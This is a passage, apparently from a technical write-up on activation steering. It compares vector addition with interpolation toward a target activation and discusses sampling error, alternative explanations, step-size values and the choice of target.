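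For the mixed concept, neither method is clearly better overall. Each percentage is based on 200 inputs, so the standard error of a difference between two of them is about 5 points, and the gaps in that row could be due to chance. But addition does much better for inputs near the target and interpolation for distant ones. This could happen if a concept has an effect only within a certain region and grows stronger along a direction inside it. A sensible method would first move distant activations into the region and then add the vector.

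Each pattern has alternative explanations. Addition can work better even for a bounded region if the starting points are close together, so the inputs need to vary widely. If a long push damages the model, interpolation can work better even for a directional concept, because shrinking the differences between activations may limit that damage. Moving activations toward m by the same fraction would show the effect of shrinking without a target concept. The test also needs several values of β, because a small push may stay within an activation plateau, and the better method may change as the displacement grows.

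If interpolation worked better for the centroid but addition worked better for the difference of means, the result would be better evidence about the targets than about the concept, since all four conditions test the same concept. One of the targets may be in a poor location. Repeating the experiment with the average of labelled examples as a third target would help identify which one.
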